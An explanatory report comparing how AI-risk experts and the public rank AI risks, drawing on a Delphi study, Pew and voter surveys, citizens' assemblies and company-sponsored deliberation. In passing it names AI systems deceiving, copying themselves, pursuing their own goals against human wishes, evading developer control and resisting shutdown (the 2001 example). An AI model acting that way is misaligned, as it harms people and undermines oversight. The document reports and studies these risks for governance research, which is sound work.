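Experts rated each risk under two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest severity under business as usual.

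| Risk | Severity, from 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe, % | Chance with mitigations, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5 | 12 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6 | 7 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0 | 12 |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0 | 11 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8 | Between 5 and 10 |

"Dangerous capabilities" means abilities such as deception, weapons design or self-copying that could cause mass harm, whether through misuse, an accident or an AI system's own goals. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems.

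The average severity scores of the five most severe risks differ by only 0.05 points. Their chances of catastrophe differ much more, because an average doesn't show how likely the extreme outcomes are. A risk that is certain to cause a few dozen casualties scores 3, and so does one with equal chances of doing almost nothing and killing over a million people. Experts put the chance of catastrophe from AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes at about 17 per cent. This is higher than their estimate for false information, even though false information is among the five most severe risks and AI pursuing its own goals is not.

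"Catastrophe" also covers more here than mass death or lasting loss of human control. A loss of $100 billion counts even if nobody dies, and so does a worldwide collapse of privacy. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe on this broad definition. Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasting tournaments in which a catastrophe had to kill about 800 million people produced estimates of between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030. A survey can avoid the ambiguity by naming a single outcome. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey of experts, practised forecasters and the public with a question about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's population.

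The 18 figures can't be added up to get an overall chance of disaster. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining them because the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

### Who the experts were

The experts came from 37 countries, but of those who gave their region, 43 per cent were from North America and 36 per cent from Europe. Two experts were from Africa and three from Latin America. The public exercises represented other regions better, since Meta's 2024 poll included India, Nigeria and South Africa. About 45 per cent of the experts worked at universities and 4 per cent at frontier AI companies, and 68 per cent were men.

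The experts were specialists in AI risk, with at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications. Some had volunteered, and people who choose to study a danger and then volunteer for a survey about it probably worry about it more than their colleagues do. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so those who rated bioweapons were largely people who study such weapons professionally. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues say it had no influence on the analysis or results.

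For one question, all the experts saw the full list of 24 risks and chose up to three that worried them most, which avoids the problem of specialists rating their own subjects. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent, followed by power centralisation (23.5), disinformation and influence (22.1), and then loss of a shared reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6 each). If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have got 12.5 per cent. Experts chose the top risk about twice as often as they would have by chance, but nearly three quarters of them did not choose it.

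### Voters and AI researchers in October 2023

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) compares the views of 118 researchers who had published at the leading machine-learning conferences with those of 396 registered American voters. Both groups answered the same questions in the weeks before the Bletchley summit. Saeri and colleagues didn't survey the public.

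Both groups rated 18 scenarios, including job losses, weaker privacy, a terrorist attack with an AI-designed biological weapon, war between the United States and China, and human extinction. For each, they estimated the likelihood, from 0 to 100 per cent, that it would happen in the next decade or two, then rated its impact on a slider from negligible to catastrophic.

Voters rated the outcomes' likelihood and impact higher than experts did. The groups differed more about how bad the outcomes would be than about how likely they were. The regression coefficient for the gap, which is not in percentage points, was 0.65 for impact and 0.31 for likelihood, where zero would mean no difference.

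The gap was especially large for misuse, such as terrorism with AI-made weapons. Voters rated misuse, compared with other risks, as both more damaging (0.60) and more likely (0.32) than experts did. They also thought the existential scenarios more likely (0.66): extinction, the collapse of civilisation, and a world government run by AI against most people's wishes. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe no class of risk that worried voters less than experts.

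The public and the experts both considered the existential scenarios much less likely than the others, but more damaging if they happened.

Voters and experts also agreed on who should manage the risks. More than half of each group chose international treaties and organisations over national governments and technology companies. About 26 per cent of voters and 15 per cent of experts chose the companies, while a smaller share of voters than experts chose national governments. The support for international bodies fits the People's Panel's call for a global governing body and the Belgian panel's interest in treaties, although neither panel saw this survey's list of options.

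Voters were more likely than experts to want AI progress slowed or paused, and less likely to want it maintained or accelerated.

Both samples had weaknesses. The researchers emailed 8,000 experts and offered each a $50 gift card, but only about 1.5 per cent completed the survey, so people with strong views in either direction may be overrepresented. The voters had answered an advertisement for a survey about "societal issues", so they were less likely to have taken part because of an interest in AI, but their number was small for a national sample.

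These results are dated, because respondents were imagining AI "much more capable" than the chatbots of 2023, and some of that AI now exists.

### A larger comparison from 2024

The Pew Research Center made a larger comparison the following year. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. The adults belonged to a panel that Pew recruits from random addresses. The experts lived in the United States and had written or presented papers at any of 21 AI conferences, including some on policy and ethics.

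| View | Public, % | Experts, % |
|---|---|---|
| Very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 66 | 70 |
| Very concerned about less connection between people | 57 | 37 |
| Very concerned about job loss | 56 | 25 |
| Very concerned about biased decisions | 55 | 55 |
| Expects AI to mean fewer jobs in 20 years | 64 | 39 |
| Expects a positive effect on the country in 20 years | 17 | 56 |
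| Wants more control over how AI is used in their own life | 55 | 57 |

In the first four rows, "very concerned" includes people who were extremely concerned.

The public was more pessimistic than the experts overall, but the gap was concentrated in certain subjects. The two groups were about equally worried about inaccurate information and bias, while the public was more than twice as likely to be very concerned about job loss. But experts were more pessimistic about some jobs: 62 per cent expected AI to mean fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33 per cent of the public. Both groups worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than that it would go too far.

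These concerns are all about harms less severe than catastrophe, so the Pew survey doesn't show whether voters still think extinction is more likely than experts do, as was found in 2023.

### Seven concerns side by side

The table below compares the experts' severity ranking with the results of five public exercises. "Not asked" means the organisers left the concern off the agenda. "None" means participants could have made a recommendation about the concern but didn't. For the OpenAI ranking, the table gives each concern's place among the eleven types of risk, excluding the safeguards.

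| Concern | Experts, of 24 | OpenAI ranking, of 11 | People's Panel | Stanford polls | Swiss assembly | AI Risk Inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Below 5th, but dangerous capabilities joint 1st | 3rd | Red line on critical roles | Not asked | Preamble only | Point 6 |
| Misuse for weapons | Joint 1st | 1st, with scams and other misuse | Review of summit only | Not asked | Cybercrime only | Point 5, no agreed position |
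| Concentration of power | 4th | 4th, with arms races | Review of summit only | Not asked | None directly | Point 3 |
| Jobs | Below 5th | 6th, with inequality | Recommendation | Not asked, but raised | One of five issues | Point 2 |
| Misinformation | 5th | 2nd, with performance | None | Asked, not ranked | Label for human-made work | Point 4 |
| Overreliance | 20th | 9th | Addiction, under awareness | Asked, not ranked | Help for dependent users | None |
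| Privacy | Below 5th | 7th, with child safety | Red line | Asked, not ranked | Legislation and courses | None |

The points in the last column appear in the order they were discussed and are not ranked. The table leaves out Anthropic's pilot, which gave every rule the same weight, and the Snohomish assembly, which could discuss only its own county's use of AI. It also leaves out the Harvard event, where six of the seven cells would read "not asked". The seventh, on loss of control, would report that 96 per cent of the audience called extinction risk a global priority.

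The two rankings are more alike than you would expect from the dispute over priorities. Misuse, misinformation and concentration of power are near the top of both, although the American voters had received no briefing. The match is only rough because the voters' misuse category combined engineered viruses with scams.

The public and the experts differed most clearly on jobs. The People's Panel, the Swiss assembly, the AI Risk Inquiry and the Belgian panel were all free to make recommendations about work, and all did. Experts didn't put the risk of inequality and unemployment among the five most severe, but they don't seem to think it minor, since it is one of only five risks to which they gave more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe even with pragmatic mitigations. Saeri and colleagues quote one expert who thinks inequality is too "deeply entrenched" in economic and social systems for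 such measures to remove.

Overreliance is a more surprising case, because the Collective Intelligence Project made it a main theme of its report to OpenAI. Experts ranked it 20th for severity, and voters also ranked the related category low. But it ranked eighth when experts chose their three greatest worries. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have weighed things the severity scale doesn't capture well, or that the risk stands out to people who don't study it. The experts also rated "loss of human agency", which includes handing key decisions to AI systems, as a separate risk. So the low severity ranking for overreliance doesn't mean they dismiss the roundtable member's fear of people losing control over their own lives.

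The Stanford column can't support any conclusion about the first three concerns. Together, the Stanford polls had more participants than all the other exercises in the table, so anyone who added up participants without checking the agendas would wrongly conclude that the public hardly cares about frontier risk.

### Why the scales can't be merged

Averaging the columns into a single ranking would be a mistake because they measure different things. The priority score in the OpenAI ranking measures preference, so one statement can gain only if others lose. A Delphi rating measures expected harm, so all 24 ratings can rise together. If every AI risk became twice as likely, the experts' severity scores would rise, but the voters' scores might not change.

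People's priorities also depend on more than how much harm they expect. A voter may put scams ahead of engineered pathogens because somebody cheated her mother last month, or because she thinks scams are easier to stop. Neither reason affects how many people a pathogen could kill. Similarly, an assembly may recommend retraining workers simply because its members could agree on it. Saeri and colleagues asked how much harm each risk would do, not how easy it would be to reduce, so their ranking doesn't show what to do first.

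Comparing rankings instead of scores doesn't solve the problem, because rankings depend on how the organisers divided up the list. The Delphi study lists three information risks: false information, disinformation campaigns and the loss of a shared reality. Disinformation campaigns were among the top three worries of 22.1 per cent of the experts, and the loss of a shared reality was among those of 21.6 per cent. If the study had combined these two, the new category would have got between 22.1 and 43.7 per cent, depending on how many experts chose both. It could easily have overtaken weapons and cyberattacks, which got 26.8 per cent. But the weapons category also overlaps with dangerous capabilities, and combining those two could have put weapons back in front.

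The time spans also differ. The Delphi experts looked five years ahead and the 2023 respondents looked a decade or two ahead, while the voters in the OpenAI ranking were given no time frame. Someone who expects AI systems to escape human control in 2040 would be right to give that risk a low score in the Delphi study and a high one in the 2023 survey.

A good way to compare experts with the public is to ask both the same questions, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues did. A better test would also let both groups deliberate first. Organisers could give a citizens' panel the Delphi questionnaire and the experts' anonymous comments, then check the panel's ratings after three rounds.

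### Does the public fear the present and experts the future?

There is only weak evidence that ordinary people care about the harms AI does now rather than disasters it might cause later. A common view holds that they do, and that experts are the ones who care about the later disasters. In 2023, American voters thought existential scenarios more likely than machine-learning researchers did. In the OpenAI ranking, statements about advanced AI ranked higher on average than those about jobs or privacy. In the Swiss survey, slightly more people were seriously concerned about uncontrollable AI than about job losses. The Swiss assembly's proposals and most of the People's Panel's recommendations do fit the common view, but people can fear something without writing a proposal about it.

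The claim that experts neglect present harms is also weak. Two of the five risks that experts considered most severe, false information and power centralisation, are already causing problems. In the Pew survey, experts were as worried as the public about bias, which campaigners often cite as an example of this neglect.

The division into present and future is also unclear. Job loss usually counts as a present harm, but Pew asked about the number of jobs over the next 20 years, while the Delphi experts estimated the chances of catastrophe only up to 2030.

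Voters may not separate geopolitical risks from catastrophic ones as sharply as experts do. In the 2023 survey, voters who thought one kind likely also tended to think the other likely, while experts' estimates of the two were less closely related. Gruetzemacher and colleagues interpret this as a sign that voters link misuse to political and economic trouble, and that trouble to catastrophe. That reasoning is sensible, but the same pattern would appear if some voters were more pessimistic than others about everything.

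Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that policymakers should balance their efforts across all classes of risk, "effectively nullifying" the debate over near and distant dangers. This goes too far. The survey shows that both groups take many risks seriously, but respondents didn't have to choose which risks they would accept less protection against to get more against others, and that choice is the subject of the debate.

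Experts also disagree, so there is no single expert view to compare with the public's. Saeri and colleagues found that experts differed most about the extremes, including how likely catastrophe is. In comments on AI systems pursuing their own goals, one expert predicted that by 2030 frontier models could complete engineering tasks of 40 to 80 hours on their own, making sustained attacks on infrastructure possible. METR put public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026, so this may happen sooner. Another expert wrote that harm comes from "human values imprinted into the model, not because AI has its own goals".

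The choice of experts may matter more than the difference between experts and the public. In the Pew survey, 47 per cent of the conference authors were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 11 per cent of the public. The machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2023 were also less worried than voters. However, the AI risk specialists in the Delphi study gave most of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years. Campaigners can therefore make the public look more relaxed than the experts by citing the risk specialists, or more worried by citing the conference authors.

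Experts' views also varied by employer and gender. In the Pew survey, 60 per cent of experts at universities had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those at private companies. Among experts, 63 per cent of men but only 36 per cent of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. That 27-point gap is not far short of the 39-point gap between experts and the public as a whole.

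Experts are also uncertain about the pace of progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A citizens' panel that expects a danger sooner than most experts do has therefore not necessarily misunderstood the technology.

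## Why catastrophic risk seldom led the conclusions

Many people fear uncontrollable AI when researchers ask them about it directly. In the Swiss survey, nearly two thirds of respondents were seriously concerned about it. Yet none of the lottery-selected panels and assemblies made a recommendation devoted to preventing an AI catastrophe. The table shows how far each of the main exercises pursued the subject.

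| Exercise | On the agenda? | Raised by participants? | In the conclusions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI risk ranking | Open question about safety | Unclear who wrote the statements | Sixth of 15 categories, no recommendation |
| People's Panel | Only through the summit | Yes, AI as a weapon of mass destruction | In the review, not the recommendations |
| Stanford polls | No | Not reported | No |
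| Anthropic's pilot | Three seed statements | Yes, in four statements | Two of 75 principles |
| Belgian panel | Open question about risks | War, but not loss of control | Rules for AI in war |
| Swiss assembly | In the survey beforehand | As a limit on AI's autonomy | Preamble only |
| Snohomish assembly | No | Not reported | No |
| Harvard event | Yes | The speaker raised it | No joint conclusions |
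| AI Risk Inquiry | Yes | The moderator raised it | Yes, but no call for a pause |

Only the AI Risk Inquiry had to write recommendations about severe risks, and only it made those risks a main subject of its conclusions. Its members had also paid to discuss global threats, and the Harvard audience had chosen to attend a talk on extinction. The exercises on catastrophe attracted people who already worried about it, and the exercises that selected participants by lottery covered other topics. The table therefore doesn't show whether people address catastrophe because they are asked to or because they were already worried about it.

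### Organisers seldom asked

Catastrophic risk may be missing from the conclusions because nobody asked about it. The Stanford polls and the Snohomish assembly left it off their agendas, and their published results don't mention it. The Swiss survey asked about it directly and found widespread concern.

Organisers often settle the subject with a partner before they recruit anyone. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* lists its projects by partner and "core question". With Anthropic, the question was which principles of behaviour the public wants AI to follow. With Creative Commons, which publishes free copyright licences, it was how the organisation should respond to the use of openly licensed work in AI training. Both questions leave participants little room to discuss whether anyone should build more powerful models.

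The failure to ask about catastrophe explains the silence of most participants, who were in the largest exercises, but it doesn't explain the three exercises with open questions. The Belgian government asked its panel about the risks of AI in general, the Swiss members chose their own subjects, and the People's Panel spent a week reviewing a summit on frontier AI. All three could have made a recommendation about catastrophe.

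### Members learnt about the tools in front of them

Another possibility is that lessons and demonstrations directed people's attention to present-day AI. If so, participants would talk mostly about what organisers showed them, and people who received no lessons would mention catastrophe more often than those who spent days trying out chatbots.

The pilots fit this quite well. Voters in the OpenAI ranking and Anthropic's pilot received almost no teaching, and both exercises produced statements about AI taking over or ruling people. The Belgian panel also fits. According to Petit and Oleart, its organisers gave no initial briefing on what AI is. Members instead saw demonstrations of 15 kinds of application, in fields such as medicine, employment, media and defence, and all four fields later became themes of the panel. This panel, which saw military applications on its first day, was also the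 only one in the table to propose rules for AI in war.

Demonstrations could plausibly have this effect because members who have just spent a morning with a chatbot may take a later question about "AI" to be about chatbots. At a discussion that Connected by Data held about the People's Panel, Octavia Reeve of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, pointed to findings that people's attitudes to AI change with the use they are asked about.

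But other evidence fits this explanation poorly. The Belgian organisers also gave members a list of books, films and television series that included *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a spaceship's computer kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it. The plot resembles the self-preservation argument that the AI Risk Inquiry discussed, yet the Belgian panel wrote nothing about AI systems escaping control. A reading list is a weaker influence than a live demonstration, though, and some members may never have looked at it. The People's Panel is a clearer exception. Its members learnt about the limits of ChatGPT on Wednesday and still asked for protection against AI as a weapon of mass destruction on Friday.

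Members' opinions can also influence which experts they hear. Petit and Oleart report that the Belgian organisers thought members were very critical of AI in the early sessions, and changed the choice of experts for the last session to "re-balance" this. A future assembly could test the effect of its materials by dividing members at random on the first day. Half would try out chatbots while the other half learnt how researchers test models for dangerous abilities, and the organisers would compare the concerns each group wrote down before the two groups met.

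### The final documents had little room for it

The format of the final document may also have kept catastrophic risk out of the conclusions. If so, participants would have raised it in discussion but left it out of their proposals, and it would still appear in parts of the report with fewer rules.

This closely matches the People's Panel and the Swiss assembly, which both raised concerns that their proposals left out. The People's Panel made its request about weapons in its review of the summit, where members only had to list what they wanted to hear more about. The Swiss assembly called for limits on AI's autonomy in a preamble made up of closing remarks.

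Panel members usually have to specify who should do what in a proposal. They can write "Employers should pay into a training fund" in a few minutes from their own experience of work. It is much harder for a group with one morning left to specify who should do what about a model that might evade its developer's control. A facilitator who wants a finished list by the end of that morning will sensibly encourage proposals like the training fund.

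Catastrophic risk was even less likely to lead the conclusions when a panel considered rules for a product or local service, because neither a company's rules for its chatbot nor a county's policy on its own use of AI can determine who may train a frontier model.

The Belgian panel is the main counterexample. Petit and Oleart explain that the government asked for broad "visions" rather than precise recommendations, so members could have expressed a fear without having a solution. They still didn't mention loss of control in the sense used by AI safety researchers. In Snohomish, nobody seems to have used the appendix to raise catastrophic risk either. The required form explains why a concern that members had raised didn't become a proposal, but not why other groups never raised it.

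### Some members may have preferred general oversight

Participants may also have considered catastrophe and decided that general oversight of AI was the best response. This would be the most meaningful explanation, because they would then have deliberately left out a specific recommendation on catastrophe. If this is what happened, they would have discussed specific measures against catastrophe, compared them with broader rules and given reasons for choosing the broader rules.

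The AI Risk Inquiry comes closest. Its members discussed a pause, doubted that anyone could enforce it, and recommended international regulation and safer design instead. The OpenAI ranking provides weaker support. Statements about oversight and governance ranked higher on average than those about advanced AI, but the voters didn't discuss the choice. The People's Panel heard about frontier risks and then asked for a global governing body. However, Davies doesn't say that members chose this body to address the problem of weapons, and they wanted it to include citizens and the global south, which suggests that representation mattered to them at least as much as weapons did.

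This explanation doesn't apply to the Stanford polls or the Snohomish assembly, because their participants had no occasion to make this comparison. It is unclear whether the Swiss members made it, since the published report doesn't reproduce their discussions.

The four explanations can all be partly true. A concern has to come up in discussion, be chosen as one of the group's themes and stay in through drafting. With an even chance at each step, it would reach the final list only one time in eight, even if nobody tried to keep it out. Most omissions of catastrophic risk probably happened at the first step, because the exercises with the most participants never asked about it. In the smaller exercises that left the subject open, the materials and the required output seem to have mattered more. Only the AI Risk Inquiry provides good evidence that people considered specific measures to prevent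 catastrophe and chose something more general.

### Can general demands answer a risk they don't name?

A recommendation can reduce catastrophic risk without mentioning it. A law that requires independent tests before release could cover whether a model helps people make biological weapons, as well as whether it is biased. The Belgian panel suggested that Europe should be able to force companies to withdraw AI systems. That power would be useful if a model turned out to be dangerous, although withdrawal would come too late if thousands of people had already downloaded the model. Human approval of important decisions and a global governing body could also reduce the risk.

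Some participants also wanted more than consultation. The joint report *Perspectives from the AI Fringe* quotes a member of the People's Panel who thought citizens "need to say, no that's gone too far", but also need to welcome medical advances. A public body with the power to say no could object to a frontier model even if the body was set up with other concerns in mind.

But a panel can call for oversight without demanding action on catastrophe, since someone who worries only about deepfakes would also support a regulator. A regulator with 100 inspectors could send 90 to check recruitment software and 10 to test frontier models, or the other way round. Either choice would satisfy a panel that had asked for oversight, but they would protect people against very different harms.

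General demands can also be mild. In 2023, the European Commission asked a panel of 150 EU citizens how to guide the development of "desirable and fair virtual worlds". Petit and Oleart found that only one of the panel's 23 recommendations mentioned binding legislation and only one mentioned penalties. Most called for companies to comply with the panel's suggestions, without saying what should happen if they didn't.

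Governments can therefore fairly say that strict rules on frontier AI are compatible with what these panels wanted, but not that the panels asked for them.

### Deliberation that companies pay for

Companies had a great deal of control over the largest exercises. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024), a technical paper for the Global Citizens' Assembly Network, examines projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned. It considers how the projects relate to the broader aspirations of deliberative democracy, and covers the context in which each company acted, the purpose and remit of its project, and the outcome. These details matter because a sponsor can limit the public's influence by choosing a convenient moment, setting a narrow remit, or doing nothing with the answer.

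Critics call the worst form of such control "citizenwashing", which means creating the illusion of acting for a representative group of people without seriously considering what they say. Petit and Oleart apply the term to European institutions, but the definition they use also covers private organisations. For example, a company could cite a thousand participants in support of a product after asking them only about its settings.

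One way to judge this is by how much power the public gets. Ovadya and colleagues define six levels of this power, and the table applies them to a hypothetical decision about releasing a model that might help people make weapons.

| Level | Role of the public process | What it would mean for the release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The company decides alone |
| 1 | Gives advice | The company asks a panel, then decides |
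| 2 | Writes a decision that applies unless vetoed | The company can overrule the panel only under rules set in advance |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The panel can stop the release |
| 4 | Starts automatically | A worrying test result triggers a binding panel |
| 5 | Also decides how such processes work | The public system can change the test that triggers a panel |

Meta's polls, Anthropic's pilot and OpenAI's survey all match level 1, because the companies decided when to ask, what to ask and how to use the results. The Belgian panel and the Snohomish assembly also match level 1. Public sponsorship may change which subjects participants discuss, but it doesn't automatically give them more power.

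Supporters of company exercises can reply that companies make many of the decisions that matter, so they can act on public advice immediately. Meta says its 2022 forum on bullying in virtual reality played a direct role in its decision to offer "mute assist", a tool that uses automatic speech detection in public virtual worlds. According to Ovadya and colleagues, Anthropic used one clause from the public's constitution to train a model that it released. An independent assembly with a much broader question may produce a report that nobody acts on. The Belgian organisers described their panel as partly a message to society, and Petit and Oleart conclude that it was never meant to serve a concrete policy goal.

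Ovadya and colleagues, two of whom worked at Meta, also argue that companies have practical reasons to share power. Public processes could harm them less than losing trust or being forced to restructure, and could settle disputes that keep a company from acting. They might also make it easier to slow a race between developers, for example by giving a company a credible way to show that its intentions are good.

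The reply is a convincing reason to ask companies' questions, but not to ask only small ones. One clause and one mute tool are modest results from several years of work. Release decisions are real decisions too, and Ovadya and colleagues mention them as a possible use of level 2. Meta says it looks for topics that are significant, involve difficult trade-offs and affect more than one product. Publicly releasing powerful model weights meets all three conditions at least as well as a chatbot's memory does.

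Companies still have a good reason not to hand over such decisions at once. Ovadya and colleagues warn that a binding process can lock in a bad decision if participants are poorly informed or unrepresentative. A panel that misunderstood a test for biological risk could approve a model that should not be released. Companies could start at level 1 with a question about release, publish the panel's full answer and explain any decision to ignore it. They would then find it harder to excuse leaving catastrophe off the agenda, but would not have to accept every recommendation.

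### What should the next assemblies decide?

By 2026, supporters of public deliberation were debating what to ask more than whether to hold it. Kevin Frazier argues for looking beyond polls in his introduction to an interview with Audrey Tang, *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026). He writes that demand for regulation has risen sharply, but that polls show only broadly which rules people want and who should make them.

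In August, Landemore proposed a consultation in three stages. Companies would first use their chatbots to ask people what they want AI to do, what it should never be allowed to do and who should govern it. Participants would then discuss the results with each other online, helped by AI facilitators. Finally, local and national assemblies would send their conclusions to a global citizens' assembly, which could confirm, change or replace the earlier drafts. She would prefer to start with meetings in person, but thinks there may not be time.

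Landemore thinks fear is a poor way to organise people, and wants them to help write a positive account of what AI is for. She criticises *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about a race to superintelligence, for treating the public as people to protect rather than people who decide. She also faults companies' existing efforts. She advised OpenAI's grant programme and says it fell far short of what the company's reach could support. She thinks Anthropic's pilot showed that public input can improve a model. The company still had a small internal team write the constitution it published in January 2026, with advice from the model and a few outside experts.

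She admits that chatbot users may not represent humanity and that models may distort what people say. *The Economist* compared 25 leading models with the World Values Survey, which covers 88 countries, and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's. Using several models and recording their disagreements would help a little, but a few companies would still control the models. The later stages are meant to correct this.

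The kind of agreement Landemore hopes for is a harder problem for catastrophic risk. The resulting constitution would have the force of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court enforces the declaration as a treaty, but governments that ignore it damage their reputations. Landemore concedes that many signatories violate it. A human rights norm can still do much good when some governments break it, whereas a single developer that ignores a rule against releasing a dangerous model could cause the catastrophe the rule was meant to prevent. Asking what AI should "never" do will probably produce near-universal agreement that it shouldn't kill people, without settling what anyone would give up to prevent that.

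In their September essay, Landemore and Tang call for a global assembly on the pace of frontier AI. Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had just said that AI companies should slow progress. Landemore and Tang argue that this isn't enough, because the companies fear losing to each other, as do the American and Chinese governments. They compare the situation to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them cooperate, but each is tempted to leave and catch a hare alone.

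The table gives invented payoffs for one company with one rival.

| The company's choice | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If p is the chance that the rival slows down, the company expects 4p from slowing down and 3p + 2(1 − p) from racing, so slowing down is better when p is more than two thirds. The company prefers a shared slowdown to winning the race, so it needs assurance, rather than force, to slow down. Landemore and Tang say this assurance requires verification and a witness that all sides find credible. Evaluators inside the companies could provide some verification, but they would not convince a rival government if the companies hired them and set the standards. Landemore and Tang therefore want an assembly independent of companies and governments.

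More rivals make the problem harder. If each of five rivals is 90 per cent likely to slow down, independently of the others, the chance that all five do so is only 59 per cent, below the two thirds needed in the example. Better verification could raise that chance.

The argument also depends on how dangerous people think the race is. If racing while the rival slows down were worth 5 instead of 3, the company would do better to race, whatever the rival did. The stag hunt would become a prisoner's dilemma, and assurance alone would no longer work. Landemore and Tang think a shared slowdown is worth more because a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including whoever holds it. A government that considers catastrophe very unlikely may disagree. An assembly could show what a cross-section of humanity wants, but it couldn't inspect a secret data centre or make that government value safety more.

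The assembly might also not want a slowdown. In Meta's 2024 poll, majorities in all five countries were positive about AI. People with such views could still support a pause, but an assembly that represents humanity would have many members from countries where people are hopeful about AI. The essay's introduction presents the assembly as a possible way to slow dangerous development, so its organisers would need to show that they would accept a conclusion against a slowdown. Otherwise they would invite the same complaint as Meta, that the sponsor chose the question with an answer in mind.

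**Which decisions suit an assembly.** A narrower proposal comes from Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*. The essay, published on a forum in August, separates four tasks:

- Assemblies are well suited to deciding what society values and how much risk it will accept.
- They are badly suited to working out what caused a technical incident, which calls for speed, expertise and sometimes secret information.
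- They can't manage an emergency themselves, but they can decide beforehand what officials may do in one.
- They can judge afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately.

If a model might help someone make a pathogen, experts would test it, and an assembly would say how much risk justifies blocking its release. Members wouldn't need to see dangerous laboratory instructions. They could also decide in advance whether the state may order a company to switch off a model, and later review how officials used that power.

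Values and diagnosis are hard to keep apart. A group told that a catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance will probably want different rules from a group told one in five, so the experts who supply the estimate greatly influence the supposedly separate decision about values. One remedy is to ask members for conditional rules, such as the highest risk at which a company may release a model and how sure the evaluators must be, which they could set without deciding which expert is right. Limits on emergency powers are also difficult because an assembly can't foresee every emergency and may forbid a response that officials turn out to need.

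Campaigners who want deliberation at every level offer several designs. Connected by Data's *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* sets out five options, and the group's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) summarises how some of them would work. In a deliberative review, regional panels and public delegates would comment on AI summits or scientific reports, much as the People's Panel did in London. An independent global assembly would combine a core group chosen by lottery with assemblies that communities organise themselves. In distributed dialogues, local partners would hold discussions within a shared framework and contribute to a global report.

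Citizens' Track on AI wants both community assemblies and global deliberation to be central to international AI governance. It held workshops in September 2026 to design a toolkit for communities. It argues that people affected by decisions about AI should have an informed say in them, and that experience of AI differs greatly between places. One global assembly of a few hundred people would miss much of this variety.

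In local discussions, communities will understandably talk about schools, jobs and data centres, as the residents of Snohomish County did. A global report that adds up a thousand such discussions could make catastrophic risk look unimportant, although hardly any of the groups had been asked about it. Asking every group the same question about frontier AI, with the same balanced briefing, would largely solve this. The organisers' incentives also need watching. Missions Publiques, a consultancy that helped run the Belgian panel, supports the Citizens' Track, and Petit and Oleart report that it had earlier lobbied the European Commission for a panel on technology.

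Some people concerned about AI safety anticipated this problem. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, an early 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicted that most national assemblies would dilute the subject of catastrophic risk. It compared them to an imaginary climate assembly in the early 1970s that called air pollution important and climate change a long-term problem. Politicians could have cited such a verdict for decades. The post suggests that scientists speak in public so that assembly members know whom to invite, and that well-informed people consider volunteering where assemblies accept volunteers.

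Inviting scientists is a reasonable way to fill a gap in the programme, as long as members also hear from experts who disagree. Recruiting members is riskier. The post warns against flooding assemblies with applicants from the effective altruism movement or trying to make every discussion about safety. But even a few volunteers who joined to promote safety concerns could change a small group's conclusions, and nobody could then tell whether its concern about catastrophe came from the public or from the campaign.
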